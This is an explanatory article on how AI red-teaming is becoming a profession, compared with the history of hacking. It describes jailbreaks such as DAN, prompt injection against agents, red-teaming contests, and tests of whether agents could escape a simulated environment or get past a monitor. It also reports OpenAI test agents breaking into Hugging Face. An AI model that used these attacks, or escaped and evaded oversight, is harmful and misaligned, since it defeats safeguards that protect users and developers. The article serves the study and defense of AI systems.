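# Professionalization of AI red-teaming compared with the security profession's path

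## What is AI red-teaming, and how did hacking become a profession?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI model, or a product built on one, to find security weaknesses or harmful behavior. AI companies use their own staff, outside firms and freelancers to do this, and they open some of their systems to paid contests. Government testers also do it. The term comes from computer security, which took it from the military. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to play the attacker against it.

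The term "AI red-teaming" covers two quite different jobs. In one, a security tester attacks an AI assistant that can read a company's email and files. The tester hides an instruction in a document and sees whether the assistant, after reading it, sends private data to an outsider. In the other, a biologist tries to get a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, then judges whether its answers would be of real use to someone without training. The tester knows the attack has worked when the data gets out, but another biologist might judge the same chatbot answer differently. The tester's job grew out of a trade several decades old, while the biologist's has existed for only a few years.

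Computer security also began with hobbyists, whom companies regarded as nuisances or criminals, and it grew into a field with firms, salaries and certificates. That makes it the obvious comparison for what AI red-teaming may become, although the two fields differ in several ways.

### The basic terms

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, while an ordinary one may unblock only a single request. *Safeguards* are all the measures meant to stop misuse of a model: training it to refuse, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those that look harmful. *Prompt injection*, which the security tester above used, means hiding hostile instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone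 else. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

A *software vulnerability* is a defect in code that an attacker can use to do something the system should not allow. A *model flaw* is any reproducible way in which an AI model or its safeguards fail. The separate term is useful because a programmer can often fix a vulnerability with a small change to the code, but no line of code controls a model's tendency to comply with a certain kind of request. Models also do not answer the same way every time, so testers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result.

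AI red-teaming takes other terms from security largely unchanged. *Rules of engagement* are the written limits of a test: what the testers may attack, by what means, and when they must stop. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. *Coordinated disclosure* means privately telling the maker of a system about a flaw, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. A *safe harbor* is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution and bans. A *contractor red-team network* is a pool of outside testers whom an AI company or its vendor calls on for particular jobs.

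"AI red-teaming" can also mean using AI to attack ordinary computer systems, the subject of *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), or breaking into an AI company, as a foreign intelligence service might, to steal its models or sabotage its work. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, many firms sell red-teaming of AI systems, but there is no common standard yet for testing an AI company against attackers that capable. Clients often give testers too little money, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to make anyone fix the problems the testers find.

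### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Lieutenant Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son developed the game, using blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In the United States, the practice took shape during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of AI testers, attributes the color to the Soviet Union alone. In both accounts, an organization assigns some of its own people to act as the enemy and look for weaknesses in its plans.

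The reason is that people judge their own plans too kindly. *Red Team* (Begley, 2016), a review of Micah Zenko's book of the same name, gives the book's theme as "you cannot grade your own homework." After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams, and the Army ran a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question assumptions and argue the contrary case. Red-teaming in this older sense doesn't require a computer and can start before anyone has built anything.

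The term "red team" entered computing through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, which formed red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. In June 1997, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces in an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published declassified records on the exercise. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes it as the first large-scale exercise designed to test the country's response to an attack on its information infrastructure. The red team found significant vulnerabilities, and the exercise led to the creation of what later became US Cyber Command.

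A 2022 test is an example of what security red teams do now. A team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian cyber defense agency, broke into the network of a large infrastructure operator and moved between its many sites. As WTOP (2026), a Washington news station, recounts in a sponsored series, a login check requiring a second proof of identity kept the team out of one key system. But the operator never noticed the intruders, even when they deliberately tried to set off its defenses. The exercise tested the operator's staff and procedures as well as its software.

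Most people in AI had never heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a Generative AI Red Team competition at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Thousands of people signed up to attack eight large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by typing messages to them. Challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a math problem, or to reveal a credit card number that the organizers had made up. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, objected afterward that this was closer to stress testing than to what security people call red-teaming. The competition drew attention to AI safety, meaning harm from misuse or malfunction, and away from AI security, meaning defense against people who would steal a model or tamper with it.

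Majumdar and colleagues, writing from the military side, make a related complaint that AI companies mostly test finished models for bad outputs. They think a red team should ask much earlier whether the system is a good idea and how it could fail once real people use it.

People who do AI red-teaming also disagree about what it is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), testers at outsourcing firms described their job as simulating hostile hackers to find security holes. A risk management expert compared red-teaming to content moderation done in advance, and another participant called red teams "security guards for generative AI."

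*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialized branch of security red-teaming, and that the security tester and the biologist belong in one field. It draws on an earlier review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the usual first stages of a security test, such as agreeing on the terms and scanning the target. Opponents hold that AI differs in kind from other software, and that importing security's rules now would impose the wrong structure on something that is changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the software around it. That seems right for the assistant that reads email. It settles much less about the biologist, whose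 work ends in a judgment about biology, and for tests of that sort Sinha and colleagues themselves advise bringing in chemists or virologists.

### The path that security took

In outline, hacking became an occupation over about thirty years:

- 1993: Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where hobbyists, system administrators and academics published security holes.
- 1994: An industry association introduced the CISSP, which became one of the best-known security certificates.
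- 1995: Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered rewards to outsiders who reported bugs in it, one of the first bug bounties.
- Around 2000: The L0pht, a Boston hacking group, joined @stake, a security firm, and its members went from publishing holes in companies' products to advising companies for a living.
- 2002: Bill Gates declared security to be Microsoft's highest priority, and the company went on to hire hackers.
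- The 2000s: Much of the industry moved from publishing flaws at once toward coordinated disclosure.
- 2022: The US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law.

Hackers had a criminal reputation, and *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's 2022 history based on archives and dozens of interviews, attributes the trust they later gained to open publication of security flaws and a deliberate change of image. Supporters of publication, whose movement called itself Full Disclosure, held that secrecy protected careless companies and that administrators could defend themselves only against holes they knew about. Opponents said publication armed criminals and amounted to extortion of software makers. People with NASA addresses and hackers both posted on the Bugtraq mailing list, which let the hackers earn a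 name for skill among people with respectable jobs. New labels also helped. "White hat" hackers worked with companies and within the law, and "black hats" did not, so a hacker could now tell an employer which kind he was.

Hackers criticized Microsoft more than any other company. As Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs*, a free-software developer named Jeremy Allison released a tool in March 1997 that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT stored passwords. Microsoft denied that there was a flaw. That summer, its employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of their sharpest critics. One critic came away pleased, but another, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, said that Microsoft's people "were so not getting it." The public attacks continued for several more years before the company adopted a new policy, which a member of the L0pht described as "If you can't beat them,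 hire them." Microsoft hired people including Window Snyder, formerly of @stake, who started a conference there and invited hackers to it.

The dot-com boom, the rush to fix the Year 2000 bug and government spending after September 11 helped hackers become professionals by raising demand for people who understood break-ins. Goerzen and Coleman doubt that hackers could have benefited without the reputation they had built in the 1990s. Their history relies heavily on the memories of people who did well, so it may make the route look more deliberate than it was. Some security practitioners never wanted hackers in the profession. In a 2000 piece published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Marcus Ranum called for a hard line on professional ethics and predicted that security professionals, backed by lawyers and the police, would eventually "declare unrestricted war on hackers."

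### Five steps toward a profession

An occupation can have money and respect without being a profession in the sense that medicine and law are. In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order in which occupations become professions. People begin to do the work full time, training schools open, and practitioners form an association. They then win laws that reserve the title or the work for those who qualify, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics.

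Wilensky did not think that every trade would complete this list, or that completing it was enough. He put more weight on expertise that a trade controls for itself, combined with an ideal of service, and he expected very few occupations to reach the standing of the old professions. His survey of 490 professors, lawyers and engineers is also relevant to testers whom the tested company employs or pays. Working in a large organization weakened people's commitment to service more than it threatened their independence, and an orientation toward clients weakened the influence of professional norms.

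Wilensky (1980) wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that readers had overlooked the best idea in his earlier article, which was that a profession's knowledge must be neither too general nor too narrow. If it is too general, laymen feel they already know it, and if it is too narrow, it is "easily programmed." AI red-teaming faces both risks, since anyone can type at a chatbot and well-understood attacks are natural candidates for automation.

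Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, shifted the focus in 1988 from single occupations to the competition between them for control of tasks. He saw the steps toward a profession as partly moves in that competition. Several groups could claim the work of testing AI models: security testers, machine learning engineers, content moderators, and the biologists and chemists who can recognize a dangerous answer. An association or certificate for AI red-teamers would favor some of these groups over others.

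Security got about halfway through Wilensky's list. It has plenty of full-time work and many training courses. It also has several associations, but none covers the whole field, and their codes of ethics bind only their own members or certificate holders. It has no general license to practice, so it never completed the legal step. The 2022 policy shields anyone who does research in good faith, trained or not, from one kind of prosecution, whereas a medical license requirement keeps untrained people from practicing.

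This was partly a choice. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) advised the United States against treating security as one profession, because the field was too broad and its technology and threats were changing too quickly. It also warned that barriers to entry would keep people out when employers already could not find enough workers. The committee worried that employers may read too much into certificates, and that standards may be out of date by the time everyone has agreed on them. It proposed that an occupation within security should professionalize only when it has stable skills, clear boundaries and agreed ethics, and when there is credible evidence of a problem with the current workforce. Ernest McDuffie, who led the federal government's program for cybersecurity education, agreed, saying in Nextgov's *Feds Already Knew It's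 Too Soon for Cyber Workforce Standards* (2013), "It would be premature to start going down the road to licensing."

AI red-teaming would currently fail the committee's test because its practitioners do not agree on what the job is. Still, the idea of making it a profession predates ChatGPT. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by researchers from OpenAI, several universities and other institutions, proposed experiments with "a community of AI red teaming professionals." A growing number of AI companies had red teams by then, but their methods were at an early stage and few developers had the right expertise. The community would draw people from different organizations and concentrate on a well-defined part of AI. It could publish good practice, study cases together, hold workshops and argue for helpful policies. Members would learn to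 recognize attacks that recur across companies, and small developers could share the cost of a team that none could afford alone.

In Wilensky's terms, this was a proposal for an association, without the legal step. Brundage and colleagues considered a license for people who audit AI systems but doubted that it was feasible across so varied a field, and suggested that a narrower license might work better. They left open how wide the red-teaming community's scope should be and how its members could share findings without revealing their employers' secrets. They also saw a risk that if everyone in such a community came to attack systems in the same way, companies could feel safe against attacks that nobody had thought to try.

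## Who were the first jailbreakers, and how did some of them become paid specialists?

The first sizable community of people attacking AI formed in the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It did not form as Brundage and colleagues had imagined, with professionals from many organizations pooling what they knew. Strangers on Reddit, Discord and Twitter found that a cleverly worded message could get the chatbot to break its own rules, and they posted screenshots and borrowed one another's prompts. Hacking a phone or a computer usually took specialized knowledge, but as Inie, Stray and Derczynski observed in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), most people who could read and write English could attack a chatbot and see whether the attack had worked.

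### How jailbreaks spread

The best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "do anything now." It asked ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules, and users kept rewriting it as OpenAI blocked older versions. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection was posted on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants appeared on Discord and other Reddit forums about a month later. A forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months.

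Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, and 632 of them posted only one. Some people may have had several accounts, so the number of people may be smaller. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active belonged to a Discord user who posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

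Commenters under the posts often discussed whether a prompt worked at all. Five prompts got both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give forbidden answers, on topics from malware to legal advice, more than 95% of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time, though light rewording made the strongest ones work again.

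Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts in public, because they did not want the AI companies to notice. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. These users kept quiet so that the holes would stay open, unlike the security profession's Full Disclosure movement, which had published holes partly to get them fixed.

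*PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across several online platforms and found that 42.9% of them still appeared first on Discord, but attacks from there succeeded only 2.8% of the time. Because the models and test were different, that rate doesn't measure how much safeguards had improved since 2023, but it suggests that much of what circulated in these groups had little effect.

### Who took part, and why

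Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who wrote jailbreak prompts, by video, in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one whom else to talk to. The group included professors, software engineers, students, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked at Microsoft or Google. Hardly any companies had a formal red team for language models yet, though a few interviewees already belonged to one.

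The people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming and two called it jailbreaking, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting." After analyzing the interviews, Inie and colleagues settled on "red teaming," the label that now appears in job titles, though only a minority of the interviewees used it at the time.

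Most of them did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. An attack typically took between 15 minutes and an afternoon. People also liked the attention, and one mentioned a post that 100,000 people had seen. Many also worried about misinformation, automated hacking, or companies building products on models that an outsider could hijack. One interviewee wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have his technology under control. Another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this," which he called a banal answer.

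The interviewees described the work as collaborative and took care to credit other people's ideas. One estimated that the active core on Twitter was a dozen people. Professionals depended on the amateurs too. A member of a company red team said that when its usual methods did not fit chatbots, "we did what literally every Twitter user has been doing." An invitation-only Slack group for professional red-teamers from any employer was a small, informal version of the community that Brundage and colleagues had proposed. Most interviewees had no organized way of storing their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one.

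Inie and colleagues describe red-teaming as non-malicious, but that conclusion partly reflects their method. They recruited people who posted openly, and they concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The Discord users who wanted their prompts kept private would have been harder to find. Inie and colleagues also invited one interviewee to help analyze the transcripts, which gave them an insider's understanding but made the analysis somewhat less detached.

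Jailbreaking was far more common than the size of these communities implied. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in Britain who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). About a quarter, 231 people, had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, and half of those had tried more than once. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information were about equally common reasons. One respondent was writing a book with the chatbot's help and could not get it to describe a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of this and suggest "exploring a new technology" instead.

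Both studies found more men than women. Women made up 42% of the weekly users in the British survey but 26% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview. The researchers suspect that this kind of tinkering appeals less to women, but the others may have had different reasons for not taking part.

### From hobby to paid work

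Alex Albert had one of the quickest routes into an AI company. He was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington when he started Jailbreak Chat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. He told Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, that solving one was "like a video game." His newsletter soon had several thousand followers.

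In April 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged users to push the limits of its models but might warn, suspend or ban anyone who kept breaking its rules. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty program or a network of red-teamers.

In June 2023 Albert announced in his newsletter, under the headline *Anthropic's first prompt engineer*, that he had joined Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His website had stopped adding jailbreaks the month before, according to Shen and colleagues. His hobby had led to a job at an AI company within about half a year, though the job was writing good prompts, a skill related to breaking models. He now leads the team that helps developers build products with Claude, according to his speaker biography for the AI Engineer conference.

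Contests opened a route into the field for people who had no website or following. HackAPrompt, an international competition in 2023, had ten levels of increasing difficulty. According to Inie and colleagues, almost every level required players to make a model produce the same short taunt despite various filters and restrictions. This goal is easy to score because the phrase either appears or it doesn't. Inie and colleagues wondered whether such an artificial target had shaped players' methods. Extracting a set phrase also doesn't show that a player can recognize a dangerous answer about chemistry.

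The public exercise at DEF CON that August had broader challenges and the support of the White House. Four months earlier OpenAI had been threatening to ban persistent jailbreakers, and now members of the public, who needed no security background, did much the same thing by invitation. CSET's complaint that this was stress testing rather than red-teaming is fair, but the exercise may have been more useful for recruitment than a stricter one, since it let newcomers find out whether they had a talent for the work.

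Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, made the contest permanent in September 2024 by opening its Arena, an online platform where players compete for prize money by attacking AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the community grew to about 15,000 people, based on Discord membership. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of safety tests, the company had run 19 Arena challenges by December 2026, and it uses attacks from the contests to test new models.

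In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes. The AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Players had to use prompt injection against AI agents, which browse the web and act for a user. The rules required a human participant to drive each agent being tested. The new Arena also offers training certificates and beginners' challenges, and Gray Swan invites top players into its red-teaming community to work on real testing engagements. The company separately runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted players sign confidentiality agreements.

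The contest therefore serves as an audition for players. A score on a public leaderboard can stand in for a degree or a previous job, which is how the Melbourne lawyer could outrank people with technical training. However, it can do so only for skills that a contest can measure.

### Pliny and the decision to withhold

The most prominent jailbreaker of these years, known as Pliny the Liberator, has kept to the older practice of publishing jailbreaks openly. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, models that anyone can download, and opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for people who reported new risks in them. Pliny instead announced a jailbreak in a public post that included the lines "OPENAI: PWNED" and "GPT-OSS: LIBERATED", according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Pliny claimed to have obtained forbidden answers about drugs, weapons and malware.

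Pliny did something similar in June 2026 when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, claiming to have got past its safeguards by using several AI agents together. Anthropic said Pliny's examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because the two sides may mean different things by "jailbreak".

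Then, in July 2026, Pliny withheld a jailbreak that was said to work on all the major models, citing a disclosure period and a fear that publication would lead to model bans. The first reason is ordinary coordinated disclosure. The second would have been unfamiliar to a hacker in 1997, when publishing a hole in Windows embarrassed Microsoft but nobody expected the government to take Windows off the market.

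In 2026 the fear had some basis. Fable 5 had gone offline in June after jailbreak findings, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy. Resilient Cyber, another security newsletter, describes its return after a government export control. Simon Willison, a programmer with a well-known blog, thought the officials had misunderstood what they were looking at, and wrote that they "look ready to ban any model that can help us secure our code" (Willison, 2026). His blog also carries an account from Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the White House report on the jailbreak. She said that it involved IT experts asking the model to help find and patch bugs.

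The politics grew worse in July. OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and members of Congress proposed an AI "kill switch" bill within 48 hours of the news, according to the July 25 issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). In that climate, a published jailbreak could lead to everyone, including the jailbreakers, losing access to a model. Pliny's restraint may therefore reflect the threat of regulation more than any new trust in AI companies, and open publication could easily return if that threat receded. One prominent person's decision is also weak evidence that the community's norms have changed.

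### Were they like the early hackers?

The first jailbreakers' motives resembled those of early hackers. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Albert and others like him belonged to a tradition going back to the "phone phreaks" who manipulated telephone systems from the 1950s on, some of them to make free calls. She saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" that could turn less playful. Inie and colleagues compare jailbreaking to the worm that brought down the early internet in 1988, which its author released to see whether it could be done. The interviewee who wanted to puncture Altman's confidence had much the same motive as some people who posted on Bugtraq, the security mailing list.

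Hackers who attacked Microsoft in the 1990s said its products were too weak, whereas some jailbreakers say AI products are too restricted. Podcast Insider's *The AI jailbreakers*, a summary of a 2026 Guardian podcast, quotes the view that companies' rules amount to "a kind of information jail." People who hold this view see the safeguard itself as the defect, and they mean the word "liberated" seriously. Coordinated disclosure offers them little, because it ends with the company repairing the safeguard they want removed. Security had black hats who wanted holes left open for profit, but fewer people who wanted them left open on principle and also published under a recognizable name.

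Jailbreakers found jobs more easily than early hackers had. The L0pht's members spent years publishing flaws before they joined a security firm, and Microsoft took about five years to start hiring its critics, whereas Albert was hired after a few months. Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed already worked for large technology companies, so they had no criminal reputation to overcome. AI companies also had the security industry's example to follow, and Brockman was talking about bounties less than five months after ChatGPT came out.

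But nobody has counted how many hobbyists became paid specialists. Albert's story and the careers in Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers are well documented because they went well. The great majority of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 probably belonged to people who were never looking for a job in AI.

### Is it getting harder to enter?

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the most advanced models has shrunk. In the Arena's first competition, players broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever players could usually break them within about a day. Safeguards have improved since then, and the targets are now agents, so a tester has to set up a realistic environment and plant an attack where the agent will find it. This takes much more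 technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer. Membership of the Arena's Discord channel has not fallen, but Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work by the company.

Gray Swan's own tests support the point about safeguards. When it tested how well models resist requests for help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A casual player who succeeds once in seventy tries will probably lose interest long before getting good at jailbreaking.

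Yet Fredrikson also said that the field is open to people without technical backgrounds, and that an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience." Both statements suit his business, because scarce expertise makes Gray Swan's services more valuable and a steady supply of newcomers gives it attacks to test with. He gave no count of capable testers, and the figure of 15,000 is only the number of people who joined a chat channel.

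*Don't Listen To Me* (2024), an experiment with 92 people that compared novices and experts at jailbreaking, offers some independent evidence on beginners. Of the 46 novices, 39 tried simply asking for what they wanted, which failed. Some novices then independently came up with strategies like those already in circulation, while nearly all the experts borrowed from existing jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, note that people without technical training could jailbreak models effectively, although those who knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. This fits Fredrikson's optimism about talent and the speed of learning, but the experiment dates from the chatbot era and did not cover attacks on agents that read websites and send email.

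The two halves of his account are compatible if persuading a model and building a test have become separate skills. Gray Swan can supply the simulated environment, as it does in the Arena, and leave the player to work on the attack. A lawyer with a gift for argument could still do well that way. Working alone with only a browser, as the hobbyists of 2023 did, the same lawyer would now struggle to test the systems that companies most want tested. Newcomers therefore depend more than they used to on platform operators, who decide what they may attack and whom to invite to do more.

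## Who pays for AI red-teaming now, and under what arrangements?

Most of the money comes from the companies whose models are being tested. These AI developers fund the prizes in Gray Swan's public contest and pay their own staff, outside experts, data-work vendors and bug bounty platforms for similar work. They rarely publish what they spend or how many testers they use, so the size of the market is unknown. The arrangements differ mainly in who may work on a model without its safeguards and who decides whether the findings become public.

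### Staff and outside experts

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, and Google first publicly described its own in July 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people to attack their models. Staff testers can start well before a model's release, test it with its safeguards on or off, and report problems directly to the people who built it.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team focused on biological weapons early on. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic science education develop such weapons, so it added safeguards against that risk.

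Anthropic does not think its own testers are good enough yet. In its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, the company sets a goal for its testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programs combined. It plans to reach that goal before its models speed up AI research beyond a limit in its safety policy. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the same document that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

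Companies also turn to outside experts for knowledge their staff lack. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the most dangerous failures takes expertise in a subject, language or region that no single internal team has.

In September 2023, OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it planned to call on when a project needed them. Until then it had recruited experts for one project at a time, including more than 50 for GPT-4. It invited applications from specialists in fields including chemistry, law and linguistics. A member might work only five or ten hours a year. OpenAI paid for project work and warned applicants that they would often have to sign nondisclosure agreements.

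OpenAI's red-teaming network resembled the professional community that Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020, except that OpenAI alone chose the members and set their work. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o. It is unclear how many belonged to the network, or whether OpenAI still runs its pool of testers under that name.

### Tests that companies buy

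Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on Gray Swan's public Arena has its safeguards in place, while the private arenas sometimes offer models without them. Developers need tests without safeguards to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Gray Swan runs these tests in simulated environments. Its staff and outside testers first attack the environments to see whether an AI agent could escape, and Gray Swan then monitors what the agents do. Players in the public contest who ignore a misbehaving agent are barred from future contests.

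Data-work vendors, which pay large numbers of people, often by the task, to label data and rate AI models' answers, have moved into red-teaming. Scale AI, one of the best known, now sells it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the company's approach to testing for cyber misuse, which begins with an agreement on what counts as a violation. Testers then score the request and the answer separately, because a mild answer to an alarming request is a different finding from a dangerous answer to an innocent one. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request. Cyber experts judge whether what a coding agent builds is dangerous.

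Such a test produces scores that a client can compare across models. On 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download) gave violating answers 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading developer did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. Scale sells this service, and the rates depend on the prompts it chose and how it defined a violation, but those choices can't easily explain a gap between 44% and 1%.

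Bug bounty platforms already had thousands of registered hackers and a system for paying them. HackerOne, which runs bounties for software companies, helped Anthropic run an invitation-only program in August 2024. Participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released and could earn money for finding a universal jailbreak. HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd also sell red-teaming projects, in which a selected group tests one system for a fixed period.

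Specialist evaluators work in much smaller numbers. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, had two quite different arrangements with Anthropic in 2026. In one, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, they found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

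METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on whether the company's models might act against its wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms next time, because Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

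### Microsoft's grants to universities

In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. Under one of the alliance's two parts, Microsoft's AI red team gave 18 university labs on six continents unrestricted monetary gifts with no set deliverables. Some labs study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders.

Microsoft's gifts to the 18 labs are small. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's lab (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, Microsoft spent $450,000, or 1.5 times the prize fund of Gray Swan's latest contest. At most American universities, $25,000 would not cover a graduate student for a year, so a gift can support existing research but can hardly start new work.

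The second part is closer to OpenAI's network. Microsoft is assembling specialists to join its red-teaming directly where its staff lack language skills, technical expertise or knowledge of a particular kind of attack. The announcement does not explain how Microsoft will choose or pay them, or what they may publish.

| Arrangement | Example | Who selects the testers | Access | What they deliver | Who controls the findings |
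|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Microsoft's AI red team, since 2018 | The employer | Models before release, with or without safeguards | Problems for developers to fix | The employer |
| Expert network | OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 | OpenAI, from applicants | Models and products that OpenAI is developing | Expert judgment on particular risks | OpenAI, often under nondisclosure agreements |
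| Private contest | Gray Swan's private arenas, 2026 | Gray Swan, after vetting | Simulated environments, sometimes with unguarded models | Attacks that worked | Players sign nondisclosure agreements |
| Data-work vendor | Scale AI, 2026 | The vendor | Depends on the client | Scored requests and answers | Usually the client |
| Specialist evaluator | METR's review for Anthropic, October 2026 | METR | Anthropic's internal risk report | A written critique | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto |
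| Bounty platform | HackerOne's program for Anthropic, August 2024 | Anthropic and HackerOne, by invitation | Unreleased safeguards | Reports of jailbreaks | Mainly Anthropic |
| University grant | Microsoft's alliance, July 2026 | Microsoft chooses the labs | No special access announced | Nothing specified | The researchers |

Testers with the most access generally have the least freedom to publish. The university labs can publish what they like, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention giving them access to anything that other researchers can't test.

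### Eleven months without filters

Data-work vendors give far more people access to AI models than any red team does. Most of these workers rate answers or hold conversations that developers use for training, and some do red-teaming. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on the platforms these workers used. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the classifiers, until April 2026.

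The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors, many of which could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

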